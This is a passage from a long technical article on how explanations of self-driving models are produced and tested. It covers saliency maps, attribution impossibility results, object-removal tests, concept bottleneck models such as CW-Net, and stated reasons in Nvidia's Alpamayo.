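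The calculation leaves out the later layers, which turn image features into a steering command, so a bright region shows where the network responded to the image but not whether that response affected the steering. Bojarski and colleagues tested this separately by shifting the highlighted regions sideways in 200 images. The steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions mattered in general, but it does not show that a particular bush affected the steering in a particular image, because the team moved all the highlighted regions together, with a 30-pixel margin around them, and reported the median change.

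The steering network in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) used attention, a mechanism that gives each of 200 regions of the image a weight and multiplies the region's features by that weight before passing them on. The weights add up to 1, and software can display them directly as a heat map. Kim and Canny grouped the highly weighted pixels into clusters, blacked out each cluster in turn and checked whether the steering predictions got worse.

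Kim and Canny found that 62% and 58% of the clusters in two sets of driving recordings were spurious, and they removed these from the map. A driver who saw the unfiltered map would have seen mostly false reasons. The researchers explain that attention has to let through anything that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, so that later layers can identify it.

### Removing objects from road scenes

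Recent work scores whole objects, which are easier to name and check than patches of pixels. Goldshmidt's method, PixelSHAP, hides some of the objects in an image and estimates each object's Shapley value from how the model's text answer changes. *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025) applies the method to 250 traffic images. Annotators picked an object at random in each image and wrote a question that a model could answer only by using that object. PixelSHAP gave that object its highest score 64.7% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 63.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Choosing the largest object would have been right 38.4% of the time.

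These percentages measure how well the scores agree with people, so they test plausibility more than faithfulness. If a model based its answer on the wrong car, a faithful method would give that car the highest score, and the benchmark would count this as an error. The scores also explain only the model's written answers, and a car could take a different path while the description of the scene stayed the same.

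*What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) measures changes in the trajectory instead. The researchers tested Alpamayo 1, a driving VLA from Nvidia, on 210 front-camera images from Boston and Singapore, each with 6 to 32 detected objects. They used an image generator to remove one object at a time and fill the gap with realistic background, which avoids the problem of grey squares. They then compared the model's average trajectory with and without the object.

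Removing a bus moved the planned path by an average of 0.66 metres, compared with 0.51 for trucks, 0.48 for traffic lights, 0.46 for people and 0.35 for cars. Red lights had more than three times the effect of green ones, although software could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. These averages look sensible, but many of the rankings within a scene do not. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. One pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above another who was stepping into the car's path.

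The rankings were also unstable. Alpamayo 1 generates trajectories partly at random, so Panda and colleagues ran the test three times with different random seeds. Only about 6% of objects kept the same rank. In the paper's table, about 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there and about 15% kept their exact rank, but the paper's text gives about 15% as the share that stayed in the top three. An engineer who reported the top object from one run as the reason for a manoeuvre would often name a different object after a second run.

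The researchers suggest that the model draws on several cues together. If a car faces two red lights and a person on the crosswalk, removing any one of them still leaves good reason to stop. They also report that 49% of removals moved the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's path, and treat this as a sign that the model does not simply follow the most safety-critical object. But small random shifts would also move the trajectory closer about half the time.

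The set-up may explain some of the odd rankings. The researchers blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image, which does not show which way a pedestrian is walking. The same model might produce different results with its usual video. To separate an object's effect from chance, engineers also need to know how far the average trajectory moves between two runs on the same unedited image.

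### Maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested in two ways whether heat maps for image classifiers depend on what the network learned. First they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the heat maps changed. Then they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize, and compared their heat maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

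Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture and needs no training. A similar heat map in a car could neatly outline the vehicle ahead even if the network had learned nothing.

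With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers randomized many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had broken down. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by that pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture itself remains visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst who judges such maps by eye could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

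*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) responds that the outcome depends on the images used for the test. For a picture of a single object, two very different networks might produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight. When the researchers put several objects in each image and let only one determine the label, guided backpropagation passed as well. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful on busy road scenes. To find out, a developer would have to repeat the test with its own network and images of such scenes.

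### Why a score does not predict what a change would do

An engineer usually wants to know what the car would have done if something had been different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular scores cannot reliably show this. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete, as defined above, and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the standard version of Shapley values for machine learning, have both properties.

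Suppose the engineer looks at the shadow's score to decide whether the planner responds to how dark the shadow is. Her sensitivity is the chance that she says yes when it does respond, and her specificity is the chance that she says no when it does not. Someone who ignores the score and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem states that for any rule she might use to interpret the score,

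specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both are the levels she can be sure of for every network that the model class allows. She therefore has no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

The proof works because the score depends partly on how the network behaves near the baseline, which can be very different from the real scene. Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a network that combines any behaviour near the real scene with any score. They need only mild assumptions, mainly that the model class is flexible enough, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

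The cone and the parked car can illustrate the same problem. Suppose the planner's braking is 2 for the cone alone, 6 for the parked car alone and 4 for both, because a cone beside a parked car marks out a way past. Adding the cone before the car raises the braking by 2, while adding it after the car lowers the braking by 2, so the cone's Shapley value, which averages these changes, is zero. Yet removing the cone from the full scene would raise the braking from 4 to 6.

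The theorem is only about guarantees, so a score might still be informative for the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. On images, plain gradients and two other simple methods did no better. But the image tests were about individual pixels, so they are weaker evidence about whole objects such as trucks. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which can reliably show whether the output responds to a small enough change, but removing a truck is not a small change.

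### Attention on the right object, action in the wrong place

Even an accurate heat map of the inputs a network used does not show what it predicted from them. In Tempe, Uber's software had been detecting the pedestrian for seconds before it predicted that she would enter the car's path. A heat map centred on her would have been consistent with both the earlier, wrong prediction and the later, correct one.

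In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models (VLAs) that direct a robot arm to pick up a named object. They moved the object from where it had been during training. In one model, π0.5, attention from the words naming the object followed it to its new position, but the arm reached it in only 42 of 200 attempts and usually went to the old place.

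The researchers then blocked connections inside the network to test whether the model used the information it attended to. They did not count cases where the arm might have reached the moved object by habit, which left 29 successes. When they stopped the image-processing part from using the instruction, successes fell to zero, so the information did guide the arm. When they instead stopped the action-producing part from using the instruction directly, successes rose to 64, because that direct route had been pulling the arm towards the object's old place.

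The second change more than doubled successes but barely altered how much attention the part that produces actions gave to the moved object. Someone comparing the two attention maps would have had little reason to expect different behaviour. The evidence comes from robot arms in five simulated tasks, so it does not show how often driving models behave this way.

Samyoun, Xiao and Du report in *Attribution-Guided Multi-Object Hallucination and Bias Detection in Vision-Language Models* that objects a model invents can produce attention patterns nearly indistinguishable from those of real objects. A bright patch on an attention heat map is therefore weak evidence that a pedestrian was present.

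### The brake light on the dashboard

A network can also drive badly because it learned to rely on the wrong input. Suppose a network learns by imitation from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. Danger on the road causes both the braking and the light, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out. But the light is much easier to recognize than the many kinds of danger, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on.

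This rule does well on recordings. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, the driver brakes for three seconds, and the light appears one image after the braking starts. The rule is then right for 29 of the 30 braking images and wrong only for the first, when the driver noticed the danger. On the road, the network controls the brakes, so the light comes on only after the network brakes. Because the network brakes only when the light is on, it never starts braking. If something else applied the brakes, the network would never release them.

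de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that mistakes of this kind can make a network drive worse when it has more information. If the network could not use the dashboard, it would have to learn from the road. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) makes the comparison with two networks: one brakes when the light is on, and the other brakes for the pedestrian. Both work while the light is visible, but only the second works without it.

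Attribution could be very useful here. A faithful heat map would highlight the dashboard light, and any engineer would recognize that as wrong. The map shows only that the output depends on the light, so she would be relying on her own knowledge of how cars work. If the map highlighted a shadow under a bridge, she might not be sure whether the network had made a mistake or picked up a useful sign of merging traffic.

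Other clues about the driver's past actions are harder to find on an attribution map. A network that receives several seconds of video can detect that the car was already slowing, and may learn to continue whatever the car was doing. That information is spread across all the images, so the map has no single bright spot. De Haan and colleagues use interventions to find out which inputs the network should rely on, either by letting it act and observing the results or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations.

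### What it costs to check

Attribution can still help engineers find faults if they treat a high score as a possible cause and test it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question, then running the model many times with the relevant input changed. An engineer investigating phantom braking could use a heat map to choose five possible causes, remove each from the recorded scene and see whether the car still brakes. This is much less work than testing everything, but if the real cause isn't among the five, the tests won't find it.

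Computing time is the easiest drawback to estimate. For a scene with 15 objects, removing each one separately takes 15 runs and removing every pair takes another 105. A model with random outputs needs several runs of each test. Panda and colleagues needed roughly 9,000 runs to test single objects in 210 still images. PixelSHAP takes 35 to 65 seconds per image, according to *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic*. Engineers can run the analysis after a drive, but a supervising driver can't wait for it because a car at 60 mph covers more than 3,000 feet in 35 seconds.

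The edits also take work. Software has to find each object's outline, and errors of 10 to 30% in the outlines lowered PixelSHAP's performance by 8 to 15%. An object that the detection software misses gets no score. If the planner uses several seconds of video from several cameras, the engineer has to remove the object consistently from every frame from every camera, along with its shadow and reflections.

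## Routing decisions through named concepts

Attribution tests are too slow for a supervising driver, who needs an explanation while the car is braking. Designers can provide one by building the network so that every decision passes through a concept layer, a small set of numbers representing concepts that people already have names for, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The car can display these numbers as soon as the network computes them, and nobody has to guess which part of the image to remove.

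### Concept bottleneck models

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues named in 2020. It splits a network in two. The concept predictor turns the input into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept on a fixed list. The label predictor receives those scores, and nothing else, and produces the output. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) writes the first step as

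ĉ = σ(f(x))

where x is the input, f is the concept predictor and σ is a function that squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. For concepts that exclude one another, such as a red, amber or green light, σ also makes the scores add up to 1.

Each training example needs a label for every concept as well as the correct output. If c is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the loss is

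concept loss = −[c log ĉ + (1 − c) log(1 − ĉ)]

When a stopped vehicle is ahead, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Engineers can train the concept predictor on this loss first and then train the label predictor, or they can train both together by adding the concept loss to the loss for the final output.

All the information used in the decision passes through the concept layer, which is not true of an object head. An engineer can change "approaching stopped vehicle" from 0.9 to 0.1, rerun only the last part of the network and see what the decision would have been. This intervention test needs no edited video and very little computation.

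The drawback is that somebody has to choose the list of concepts and label them in the training data. If the list leaves out something that matters for driving, the label predictor cannot properly take it into account.

### Adding concepts to a planner that already works

Developers who have spent years training a planner will not want to retrain it from scratch with a bottleneck. Eoin Kenny and Julie Shah of MIT, with Mycal Tucker, had earlier worked on the prototype-wrapper network, which avoids this. A person picks example situations for each action, such as a sharp left-hand bend for steering left. The wrapper leaves the trained network's earlier layers unchanged and measures how closely their activations resemble those for the examples. It computes the action from these similarities, and the researchers train it to reproduce the original network's actions. The explanation then takes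 the form "steering left because this resembles that bend", but the reader still has to work out which aspect of the resemblance mattered.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) replaced the examples with named concepts. MIT developed the method, called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), with Motional. The 2024 text is a preprint, and *Nature* published the final version on 2 September 2026.

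The planner they started from generates a set of candidate trajectories and scores each one. An encoder, E, takes the recent scene, h, and one candidate trajectory, τ, and turns them into activations. A reward layer, R, turns the activations into a single number:

r = R(E(h, τ))

The planner chooses the trajectory with the highest r. CW-Net puts a concept classifier, C, after the encoder and a new reward layer, R′, after that:

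r′ = R′(C(E(h, τ)))

The researchers kept the encoder's weights fixed and retained the part that generates the candidates. They trained C to match the concept labels and R′ to reproduce the original planner's choices. The training data contained 130 million examples of driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

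The main version of CW-Net leaves the original model's encoder unaltered but uses a new final stage to decide where the car goes, although MIT News also describes the method as leaving the original model unaltered. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that the difference in driving capability was less than 1% in a benchmark against leading driving algorithms. Momchil Tomov is one of the paper's senior authors and works for Motional.

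### A choice between two trajectories

The encoder receives the candidate trajectory along with the scene, so each candidate gets its own concept scores. In a simplified example of how these scores produce a decision, the new reward layer could be a weighted sum of three concept scores, with weights of −10 for "approaching stopped vehicle", −8 for "close to cyclist" and +4 for "moving with traffic".

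| | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Moving with traffic | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −7.0 − 0.8 + 3.6 = −4.2 |
| Brake | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −2.0 − 0.8 + 0.8 = −2.0 |

The car brakes because braking scores 2.2 points higher than keeping speed. The stopped-vehicle concept favours braking by 5 points, the "moving with traffic" concept favours keeping speed by 2.8, and the cyclist concept makes no difference. If an engineer lowers the stopped-vehicle score to below 0.48 and changes nothing else, the car no longer brakes.

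If "close to cyclist" were 0.9 for both candidates, both rewards would drop by 6.4 and the margin would still be 2.2. A driver who saw "close to cyclist: 90%" on the screen would naturally assume that was why the car braked, although it had no effect on the choice. A high score can therefore feed into the decision without being a reason for it. To find the reasons, the software has to compare the scores of the chosen trajectory with those of the trajectories it rejected.

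### Three stops on a closed course

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional test vehicle with a safety driver at the wheel. Accounts of where it drove differ slightly. The vehicle tests took place on closed courses according to the preprint and on a private track according to MIT News, while Tomov writes of data collected on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a newsletter report on the published paper, probably explains the difference. It reports that a person was driving when the team made the public-road recordings used in one of its online studies. The evidence about the car's own stops therefore seems to come only from closed courses. Tomov adds that the planner was an earlier, experimental one with "notable gaps", which led to behavior for CW-Net to explain.

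In the first test, the car stopped near parked cars. Kenny and colleagues say in a footnote that this test used a parallel variant of CW-Net, which sent the concept scores to the display but not to the planner. Like a probe, the display could show what information the encoder's activations contained but not what made the car stop, so this test doesn't support the claim that the concepts caused the behaviour.

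In the second test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle," though no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped.

Removing the cone was an intervention test of the driver's explanation, and the explanation failed. The result only partly supports the display's explanation, because it would have been the same if the car had been stopping for any other reason unconnected with the cone. To test the display's explanation in the same way, one would replay the event with the stopped-vehicle score set low and see whether the planner still chose to stop. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's past training data. The concept layer cannot confirm this further claim about why the encoder's activations led to a high score, because the encoder is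 as opaque as before.

In the most instructive test, the car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that it was taking the cyclist into account. The driver became more cautious after noticing that the score for "close to cyclist" was low. Later analysis showed that the experimental planner was choosing trajectories that would have led to a collision, and that a rule-based backup system was braking when the car got too close. According to The Rundown, the perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive information about cyclists.

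The concept score was useful because it came from the planner's own activations. Anyone who judged the planner by watching the car would have concluded that it handled cyclists well, and an object list would have reassured them too, because the cyclist was on it.

A low score only suggested that the planner lacked information about cyclists. The concept classifier also misses things that the planner does have information about, so the driver could not yet tell whether the planner lacked this information or the classifier had failed to recognize a cyclist. Both problems call for the same caution from the driver, but they need different repairs. It is also unclear what "close to cyclist" could mean in this planner. If the encoder never received cyclists as input, the classifier could only have learned to recognize things that tend to accompany them, such as a certain kind of street. A high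 score would then not have proved that the planner had information about a cyclist.

The preprint mentions a fourth case, which the researchers left out of their main results. In that case, the car braked because of a fault in the part that generates candidate trajectories, not because of a concept. If every candidate involves braking, the car will brake regardless of their scores.

### Whether the display improved people's predictions

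Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 participants for the preprint. They measured how strongly participants agreed with a wrong belief about why the car behaved as it did. Average agreement was 3.37 among those who saw CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who did not.

That is a large difference, and it supports the claim that the display can correct a false impression. But the measure applies only to situations in which people start with a wrong belief, so it does not show how often a mistaken display would lead someone to abandon a correct one. Like any measure of how well people do with an explanation, it also does not test whether the explanation is faithful.

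The published version reports different studies, according to The Rundown. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed 99 participants who had passed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This comparison matters because any extra information on a screen might help people predict what a car will do. Participants who saw the concepts made better predictions, including during surprising events.

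In the public-road recordings for the 99-person study, a person was driving, so the planner's choices did not affect what happened next. A supervising driver on the road has a harder job, because they must read the display and decide whether to take over before the situation changes. The Rundown notes that nobody has established whether CW-Net reduces crashes.

### How often the concepts are right

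In the preprint, the concept scores had a precision of 23% when compared with the labels, so when the classifier reported a concept, the concept was present less than a quarter of the time. Recall was 77%, so the classifier found about three-quarters of the cases where a concept was present. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.31. These figures appear to be averages over all the concepts, because a single concept with that precision and recall would have an F1 of 0.35.

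Precision can be low partly because a concept is rare. Suppose a concept is present in 200 of 10,000 scenes. With a recall of 77%, the classifier finds it in 154 of them. With a precision of 23%, it reports the concept in about 670 scenes, 516 of them wrongly. It would still be right about more than 94% of all scenes and have a false alarm rate of only about 5%. Those figures are respectable for a classifier but much less so for a dashboard, because the driver mostly notices the concepts that light up.

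Kenny and colleagues could fairly reply, as The Rundown does, that a concept can faithfully expose a mistake inside the planner. In the cone test, the stopped-vehicle score was wrong about the road, but it was valuable because it revealed such a mistake. This kind of error supports the explanation even though it lowers the classifier's precision.

The reply covers only errors that the planner acts on. In the parallel variant, a false score may be the classifier's mistake and have no bearing on the trajectory. In the main version, every error affects the decision, so the score is always part of the cause, but the errors make its name doubtful. If a unit labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" is wrong three times out of four, it may be responding to something broader, such as places where vehicles often stop. A driver who knew that would make different predictions about where the car would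 brake.

### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score can also be accurate and still mislead. A classifier might give "approaching stopped vehicle" a score of 0.9 on dry roads and 0.8 on wet ones whenever there is a stopped vehicle ahead. Both scores count as a correct yes. But a reward layer trained on these scores can learn that 0.8 calls for earlier braking, and so respond to wet roads, even though the list has no concept for them. The driver sees "stopped vehicle: 80%" and takes it to mean slight uncertainty about whether there is a stopped vehicle ahead.

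Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that when the scores are soft, meaning that they can take any value between 0 and 1, the label predictor can use them to pick up information about other concepts or about the final answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the answer as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where Cᵢ is the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ is the network's score for it and Y is the correct output. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If knowing for certain whether a stopped vehicle is ahead removes 0.3 bits of uncertainty about braking, and the score removes 0.5 bits, the score must contain something besides the stopped vehicle. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a related measure, which is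 how much the soft score adds about the output for someone who already has the hard, yes-or-no version.

Soft concept scores can carry a lot of information that the concepts themselves do not. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested models on datasets whose concept labels contained no information about the answer, so a model that used only the concepts could do no better than guess. The standard model with soft scores still reached high accuracy. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

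Rounding discards uncertainty that a car's planner can use. The planner should probably slow a little for a 40% chance of a stopped vehicle, but it can't if it receives only "no". The 2022 work proposes running the concept predictor many times with some of its units randomly switched off, rounding the scores each time and averaging the results. This keeps a measure of uncertainty and, in these experiments, removed the leakage. A planner that scores many candidates several times a second would need extra computing time for the repeated runs.

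Leakage tends to help the network get the right answer, so engineers cannot rely on poor results to detect it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes this point and proposes a test. The engineer trains two simple classifiers to predict the output, one from the true concept labels and the other from the network's scores. If the second does better, the scores carry information that the concepts do not.

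*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more information about the answer their scores carry than the true concepts do. The excess was 0.052 for the standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, and 0.108 for a probabilistic model. Representations with more capacity seem to carry more of this extra information, though each design was trained only once, so the ranking of the last two means little.

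The fourth design measured just 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. CW-Net's parallel variant is similar. A decision that does not use the concept scores cannot depend on hidden information in them, but the scores do not explain that decision either.

Some designs explicitly give the label predictor a second route that bypasses the concepts, because the list of concepts is usually incomplete and closing that route can make the output substantially worse, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes. The main version of CW-Net has no such route. Its claim to faithfulness is therefore stronger than most, but any information from the original planner that the list doesn't cover can reach the reward layer only through the concept scores.

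The preprint's concept scores match their labels poorly, yet a system whose reward layer receives only those scores drives almost as well as leading planners. This gives some reason to suspect that the scores carry information beyond what their names describe. Alternatively, rough scores may be enough for ordinary driving, since most moments on the road offer one obviously good trajectory.

The 2025 test would help to determine whether CW-Net's scores carry leaked information. Motional could predict the planner's braking once from the true concept labels and once from CW-Net's scores, then compare the results. It could also round the scores and measure how much the driving gets worse, but rounding removes genuine uncertainty as well as leaked information, so worse driving would not by itself prove leakage.

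Eoin Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful" and that this provides certain guarantees about its explanations. In the main version, the guarantee covers the concept scores, because changing a score can change the trajectory and the reward layer receives no other information from the encoder. The guarantee does not cover whether a score matches its concept name, which depends on how well the classifier learned the concept and on what else it put into the score.

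### What the concept layer leaves out

If the concept list doesn't include "shadow", the display cannot show that a shadow affected the braking. If shadows affect the encoder's activations, the reward layer can respond to them only through the listed concepts. The driver might then see "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road and be unable to tell whether the network mistook a shadow for a vehicle or just learned to slow down in both situations. The researchers told MIT News that they could extend CW-Net to cover more concepts. A longer list would reduce this problem, but each added concept needs labels and makes the display harder to read while driving.

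CW-Net may also have different reasons for its choices than the planner it replaced, because the researchers trained it only to match that planner's choices. The original reward layer might slow the car on wet roads because of activations related to rain, while CW-Net slows it because of the stopped-vehicle score. A driver in a car that CW-Net is steering needs to know only CW-Net's reasons, but the difference matters to an engineer who uses CW-Net to find faults in the original planner and then puts the original back on the road. Faults in the encoder would probably show up in both planners, since they share it, but CW-Net might not reveal faults in the original reward layer.

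The explanation covers only how the system scores trajectories. It leaves out perception and candidate generation, which caused the fourth case, as well as the emergency braking that can follow scoring. Tomov therefore overstates what the evidence supports when he writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." In his own cyclist test, no concept triggered the braking. The car braked because the backup system overrode the planner.

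The Rundown reports that Kenny and colleagues' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios and with one type of planner. It also says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a production version must avoid distracting them.

Part of the remedy may be as simple as also displaying which component is applying the brakes. If the display had shown this, the safety driver would have known at the first stop that the planner had not chosen to brake for the cyclist. The car's software has that information without any interpretability method, because the backup system has to issue its own command to override the planner.

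## Driving models that state their reasons in words

A driving model that explains itself in sentences can mention anything, whereas a concept layer can display only the concepts on its list. A car could show "slowing because a van is reversing out of a driveway" even if nobody had trained a unit for vans or driveways, and a driver would understand it at once. But a network can produce a sensible sentence about the road without using that sentence, or the facts in it, to choose a trajectory.

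### A second network that describes the first

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) described a system of two networks. The controller took dashcam images and predicted the car's acceleration and change of course, using attention weights like those in Kim and Canny's earlier steering network. The explanation network took image features and the controller's two predictions and generated a sentence stating an action and its reason, such as "The car slows down because it's turning to the right."

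The researchers trained the controller first and froze its weights before training the explanation network, so the sentences could not affect the driving. They tried three versions of the explanation network. The first received only the image features as weighted by the controller's attention. The second had its own attention weights, but training penalised it when these differed from the controller's. The third had neither constraint and could base its sentences on any part of the image, and the researchers called its explanations rationalizations.

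Human judges then rated the explanations for 250 stretches of video. They accepted 62.4% from the network that shared the controller's attention, 66.0% from the one trained to match it and 64.0% from the unconstrained one. Each constrained network differed from the unconstrained one by only four or five stretches, so the judges found the explanations about equally good whether or not they were tied to the controller. The tie did change the explanation in some cases, such as when the controller's attention was on a slow car in front. The constrained networks gave that car as the reason, while the unconstrained one gave a right turn.

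The training text came from online workers who watched 77 hours of recorded human driving and wrote down what the driver did and why, as a driving instructor would. A network trained on this text learns what an observer would probably write. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the workers' explanations are often rationalizations, because the workers were observing rather than driving. They add that nobody can currently obtain a human explanation of what went on in the controller. For example, a driver might have slowed to look for a house number, a worker might have attributed this to a parked van, and a controller trained on the same video might slow because the road is narrow.

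### How Alpamayo produces text and a trajectory

Newer VLAs generate the text before the trajectory, so the text can at least in principle affect the driving. One example is Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, the model that Panda and colleagues tested by removing objects from its camera images. Nvidia first called it Alpamayo-R1 and renamed it in January 2026. The company's technical paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), describes three steps:

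1. The system turns camera images and a record of the car's recent movement into tokens, the units that a language model processes in sequence.
2. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason generates the reasoning text, one token at a time. Each token depends on everything before it.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, generates the trajectory. It reads the activations that Cosmos-Reason has stored for the images, the movement and the text.

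The action expert represents the trajectory as 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second, which give the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path. It starts with random numbers and improves them in a few steps. Each step computes

new a = a + δ × v(a, o, r)

where a is the current list of numbers, o stands for the stored activations for the images and movement, r stands for those for the reasoning text, v is the correction that the network calculates and δ is the size of the step. The text is an input to every correction. But o is an input too, and the network can learn a function v that hardly changes when r does.

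Generating the reasoning takes up most of the computing time. On the graphics card Nvidia used, the whole process took 99 milliseconds, including 70 to generate about 40 tokens of reasoning. A version without reasoning took 29 milliseconds.

Nvidia designed its training text, the Chain of Causation dataset, to avoid faults in earlier datasets. Some explanations in those datasets were vague, such as advice to be cautious. Others listed irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather, or cited events that happened after the driver had acted. Nvidia's labellers therefore work in two stages. They first watch the two seconds before a decision and list what might matter, such as a stopped car or a red light. They then watch the next six seconds, choose what the driver did from a fixed list of decisions, and write a sentence linking the decision to causes they already listed. The sentence should give the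 most immediate cause. If the driver is third in the queue at a red light, for example, that cause is the car ahead.

The paper used 700,000 labelled video segments. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the labels, and people labelled or checked about a tenth. The two-stage procedure kept future events out of the reasons, but the reasons are still an observer's account of why a human driver acted.

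### Training the text and the trajectory to agree

Nvidia first trains the model to imitate the labelled text and the human driver's path together. With a now standing for the human's path, the loss is

−log p(r, a | o) = −log p(r | o) − log p(a | o, r)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the labelled output. The part with p(r | o) falls as the model's text gets closer to the label, and the part with p(a | o, r) falls as its path gets closer to the human's. If the images and recent movement are enough to determine the path, the model can reach the lowest possible loss without using r to choose it.

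After this stage, the text and the trajectory sometimes did not match. In one case, the text described stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the planned path stopped halfway and never continued.

Nvidia then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several outputs for the same scene, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One part of the score comes from a large language model, which compares the model's text with the labelled text and grades it from 0 to 5. Another part rewards agreement between the text and the trajectory. A program converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, works out the intended actions from the text, and awards 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The rest of the score favours smooth paths that avoid collisions and stay close to the human driver's.

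The paper gives results for a small version of the model with 0.5 billion weights:

| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement between text and path | Average distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
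| With rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded only the reasoning, the text got better grades but matched the path less often. A developer who judged the model by how convincing its reasons were would have preferred this version to the previous one. Adding the reward for agreement between text and path corrected the mismatch and also brought the path closer to the human driver's.

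The agreement reward covers only what the car does. If a car slows because of the painted stripes on a crossing but its text reads "slowing for the pedestrian", the model still gets the full point because the text and the path match. The language model that grades the reasoning can only compare the stated reason with the one in the label.

### What training on reasons did for the driving

Alpamayo drove somewhat better than a similar model that Nvidia trained without stated reasons. On difficult recorded scenes, the closest of its six planned paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's over six seconds, compared with 0.99 metres for the other model. In 75 simulated scenarios, it left the road 11% of the time, compared with 17%. It had close encounters with other road users 3% of the time, compared with 4%, a difference of less than one scenario and well within the margin of error.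 Nvidia's *LLM Info*, a product summary updated in August 2026, reports a 35% reduction in close encounters, but in the paper that figure is for leaving the road.

These results compare two models with different training, so they do not show what the text contributes while the car is driving. Learning to write about stop signs and merging trucks may have improved the activations that the action expert uses. An extra object head can help a planner in the same way, even if the planner never receives the list of objects.

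The later models use language in more ways. According to Nvidia, Alpamayo 1.5 was trained further with reinforcement learning, accepts navigation instructions in words, and answers questions about the scene. Nvidia released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super in August 2026. This model has 34 billion parameters instead of 10 billion, takes in views from all around the car, and can mark the part of an image that an answer refers to. In all three models, an action expert draws on the activations of a vision-language model, so none of these additions forces the trajectory to depend on the stated reasons.

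Nvidia tested the original model in a car, but it now describes the Alpamayo family as "teacher" models that run in data centres. Developers use them to train smaller models for vehicles. In that setup, Alpamayo's text at best explains the teacher's decision. The smaller model might have learned to make the same decision for a different reason, just as CW-Net may have different reasons from the planner it was trained to match.

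### Driving as well without reasons or images

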